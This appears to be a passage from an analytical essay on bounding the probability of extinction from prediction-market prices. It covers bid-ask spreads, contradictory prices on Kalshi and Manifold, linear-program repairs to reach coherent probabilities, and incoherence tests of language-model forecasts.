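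In the earlier hedge for E, a trader set aside a dollar, bought three joint contracts at 30 cents each and sold three single ones at 60 cents each, for a net cost of 10 cents. If those prices are midpoints, and she has to buy at 2 cents above them and sell at 2 cents below, the joint contracts cost 96 cents and the single ones bring in $1.74. The hedge then costs 22 cents, which raises the cap on P(E) from 10% to 22%.

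| Distance of buying and selling prices from the midpoint | Cost of the combined hedge | Cost of one joint contract | Cap on P(E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 10 cents | 30 cents | 10% |
| 1 cent | 16 cents | 31 cents | 16% |
| 2 cents | 22 cents | 32 cents | 22% |
| 3 cents | 28 cents | 33 cents | 28% |
| 5 cents | 40 cents | 35 cents | 35% |

When prices are 5 cents from their midpoint, the combined hedge costs more than a single joint contract, which is also a hedge, so combining contracts no longer helps. Polymarket's prices for Anthropic's stock-market valuation were 2.8 cents from their midpoint, and a gap of that size would put the cap on P(E) at about 27%. Anyone who used only the midpoints would wrongly conclude that P(E) is at most 10%.

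Wide limits on probabilities can still be informative. *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*, by Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig, gives the example of a tournament between three football teams. Exact probabilities for all 27 combinations of results put one team's chance of winning between 32.5% and 53%, because some combinations leave a tie. Adding rough limits on how five of these ties would be decided narrows the range to 39.6–49.5%, even though the limits for one of the ties are 0% and 100%.

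The linear program can also include the other distortions in this section. Someone who thinks the value of money could put the probability behind a 20-cent price anywhere from 11% to 33% can enter those two numbers as limits. For the survival problem, we list extinction before settlement as a separate outcome and enter the price as:

P(M and the contract settles) = 0.2 × P(the contract settles)

If M is necessary for E, this constraint allows P(E) to be as high as 100%, because if extinction before settlement is certain, both sides of the equation are zero whatever the price. Judging the risk of extinction before settlement to be at most 5% lowers the cap on P(E) to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24%, but that judgement is itself an opinion about extinction.

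### Prices that contradict each other

Some sets of prices don't fit any probabilities at all. Manifold's traders once gave a 56% chance to an AI disaster with at least 10,000 deaths and a 55% chance to one with at least 1,000. Markets with real money can have the same problem. Kalshi has contracts on whether any company will announce AGI by various dates, and PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) listed these odds on 28 March 2026:

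| AGI announced before | Kalshi odds |
|---|---|
| April 2028 | 51% |
| July 2028 | 48% |
| January 2029 | 56% |
| January 2030 | 57% |
| January 2031 | 62% |

Any announcement before April 2028 is also before July 2028, so the July figure should be at least as high as the April one. A trader could buy Yes for July at 48 cents and No for April at 49 cents, spending 97 cents to get back at least a dollar.

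This contradiction may have persisted because traders had little to gain from correcting it. If each contract cost 1.5 cents more to buy than its listed price, the profit would disappear, and the buying and selling prices would be consistent. Even without that extra cost, she might have to wait until July 2028 for her 3 cents, a return of about 1.4% a year.

Traders correct many contradictory prices when they can do so quickly. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) studied Polymarket from April 2024 to April 2025 and estimated that traders had made about $40 million from inconsistent prices. Some inconsistencies were within a single market, where the prices did not add up to a dollar. Others were between markets, where the outcome of one limited what could happen in another. For example, a football team can't win by at least two goals without winning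 the match. The researchers used a language model to find related markets because comparing every combination of outcomes would have taken too long.

Their total is much higher than the $1.12 million that Gebele and colleagues found. Much of the difference is probably because Gebele and colleagues' later study counted only profits from markets with several mutually exclusive outcomes, and only where the records showed a trader completing a specific kind of trade.

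Contradictions between exchanges are harder to remove. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) compared more than 100,000 events on ten platforms from 2018 to 2025. About 6% of the events were on more than one platform at the same time, and the prices of equivalent contracts differed by 2% to 4% on average, even in busy markets. A trader who buys Yes on one platform and No on another can't cancel the bets against each other, so she has to keep money in both until they settle.

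Contracts with nearly the same title can also be about different events. Kalshi and Polymarket both have markets on the highest temperature in New York City, but Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport, so their prices may differ without contradicting each other. For the same reason, anyone who combines AGI contracts from several exchanges has to check their rules.

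### Finding the nearest coherent prices

If the prices contradict each other, the linear program has no solution, because no probabilities satisfy all its constraints. The hedging method instead gives an impossible cap on P(E). Each pair of bets that exploits the contradiction in Manifold's prices makes at least a cent. If M is necessary for E and costs 20 cents, a trader could hedge E by buying M, then add 25 of these pairs for a certain profit of 25 cents. The portfolio would still cover E but cost −5 cents, which would imply that P(E) is at most −5%. Adding more pairs would lower the cap without limit.

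We therefore have to repair the prices before calculating any bounds. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure how far a set of probabilities is from being coherent. A second linear program can find this distance, which we call d:

1. List the atoms that are logically possible.
2. Require the probability of each event to be within d of its price.
3. Find the smallest d for which some set of probabilities meets all these requirements.

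For Manifold's two questions, the smallest d is half a percentage point. Lowering 56% and raising 55% by that amount makes both 55.5%, which is coherent because every disaster that kills at least 1,000 people might kill at least 10,000. Kalshi's prices for April and July 2028 must each change by 1.5 points, which makes both 49.5%.

This distance is also the largest profit that a trader can guarantee per contract she trades, if each contract pays a dollar. The two bets against Manifold's prices make at least one cent together, or half a cent each. She can't guarantee more because the repaired prices are coherent, so no combination of bets at those prices would win in every outcome. Each actual price differs from its repaired price by at most half a cent, so trading at the actual prices can add at most half a cent per contract. Andrews and Sarkar prove that a trader can reach this limit however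 many contracts there are.

In one example, a language model gave a 40% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, a 38.33% chance that it would fall in the next, and an 81.67% chance that it would fall in either. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 78.33%, which is 3.34 points too low. Splitting the error equally changes each probability by about 1.11 points, which matches the guaranteed profit of 1.11 cents per contract from trading all three at these prices.

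#### How a repair changes the cap

Repairing inconsistent prices can raise or lower the cap on the probability of extinction. In the earlier population example, M₁ cost 60 cents and M₂ cost 30 cents, and both were necessary for E. A joint contract on the two at 35 cents would contradict the price of M₂. The smallest repair raises M₂ and lowers the joint contract by 2.5 cents each, to 32.5 cents, which caps P(E) at 32.5%. If we trusted the price of M₂ completely, we would change only the joint price, and the cap would be 30%. If we trusted only the joint price, the cap would be 35%.

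We should therefore allow larger changes to prices we trust less, such as those with few traders or a wide gap between buying and selling prices. The program can do this if we divide each change by a measure of how unreliable the price is. Several repairs may also be equally good. In this example, M₁ could be anywhere from 57.5% to 62.5% without increasing d. That doesn't affect the cap here, but in general we should calculate the bounds for all the nearest coherent sets and report the widest range.

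Adjusting inconsistent probabilities to make them consistent doesn't show which one is wrong. The 2023 figures put the probability of near-extinction at 3.39% from AI but only about 1.9% from all causes, even though the total includes AI. The smallest adjustment that makes them consistent would set both to about 2.6%. But the total was probably out of date, so it would be better to discard it and keep the 3.39%.

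Walley and colleagues describe a similar repair that widens the limits on every probability by the same amount until they are consistent. They also propose a version that reduces each lower limit by the same proportion, which changes small lower limits less. Subtracting half a percentage point from a lower limit of 1% halves it, while reducing it by 1% of its value only lowers it to 0.99%.

#### Contradictions in conditional bets

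Conditional prices need a stricter test of consistency than whether a trader can guarantee a profit. Walley and colleagues consider someone who thinks that if B happens, A has a 60% chance and not-A has a 50% chance. These chances are inconsistent because they add up to 110%. But a trader can't use them to guarantee a profit, because the bets are cancelled if B doesn't happen. Walley and colleagues therefore look for combinations of bets that lose money whenever at least one of the bets goes ahead.

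Manifold's questions about what would happen after an AI catastrophe need this test, because one may never happen. The usual linear program can also give wrong answers about conditional probabilities when the other prices allow the condition to have zero probability. Walley and colleagues provide methods that work in these cases too.

#### Checking forecasts that nobody can score

Andrews and Sarkar created their measure to test language models, which people increasingly use for forecasting. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events about a stock's return the next day, usually in separate conversations. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per contract for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions together, its contradictions almost disappeared. They increased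 when the researchers added questions about two events happening together, or an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%.

The measure doesn't depend on what eventually happens, so it also works for forecasts of extinction. A researcher could ask a person or a language model for P(E), the probabilities of several precursors and the joint probabilities of E with each of them, and then calculate how far the answers are from coherent. A low incoherence score on a few questions is weak evidence of consistency, since adding questions can reveal new contradictions but can't remove old ones. Coherent forecasts can also be absurd. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.
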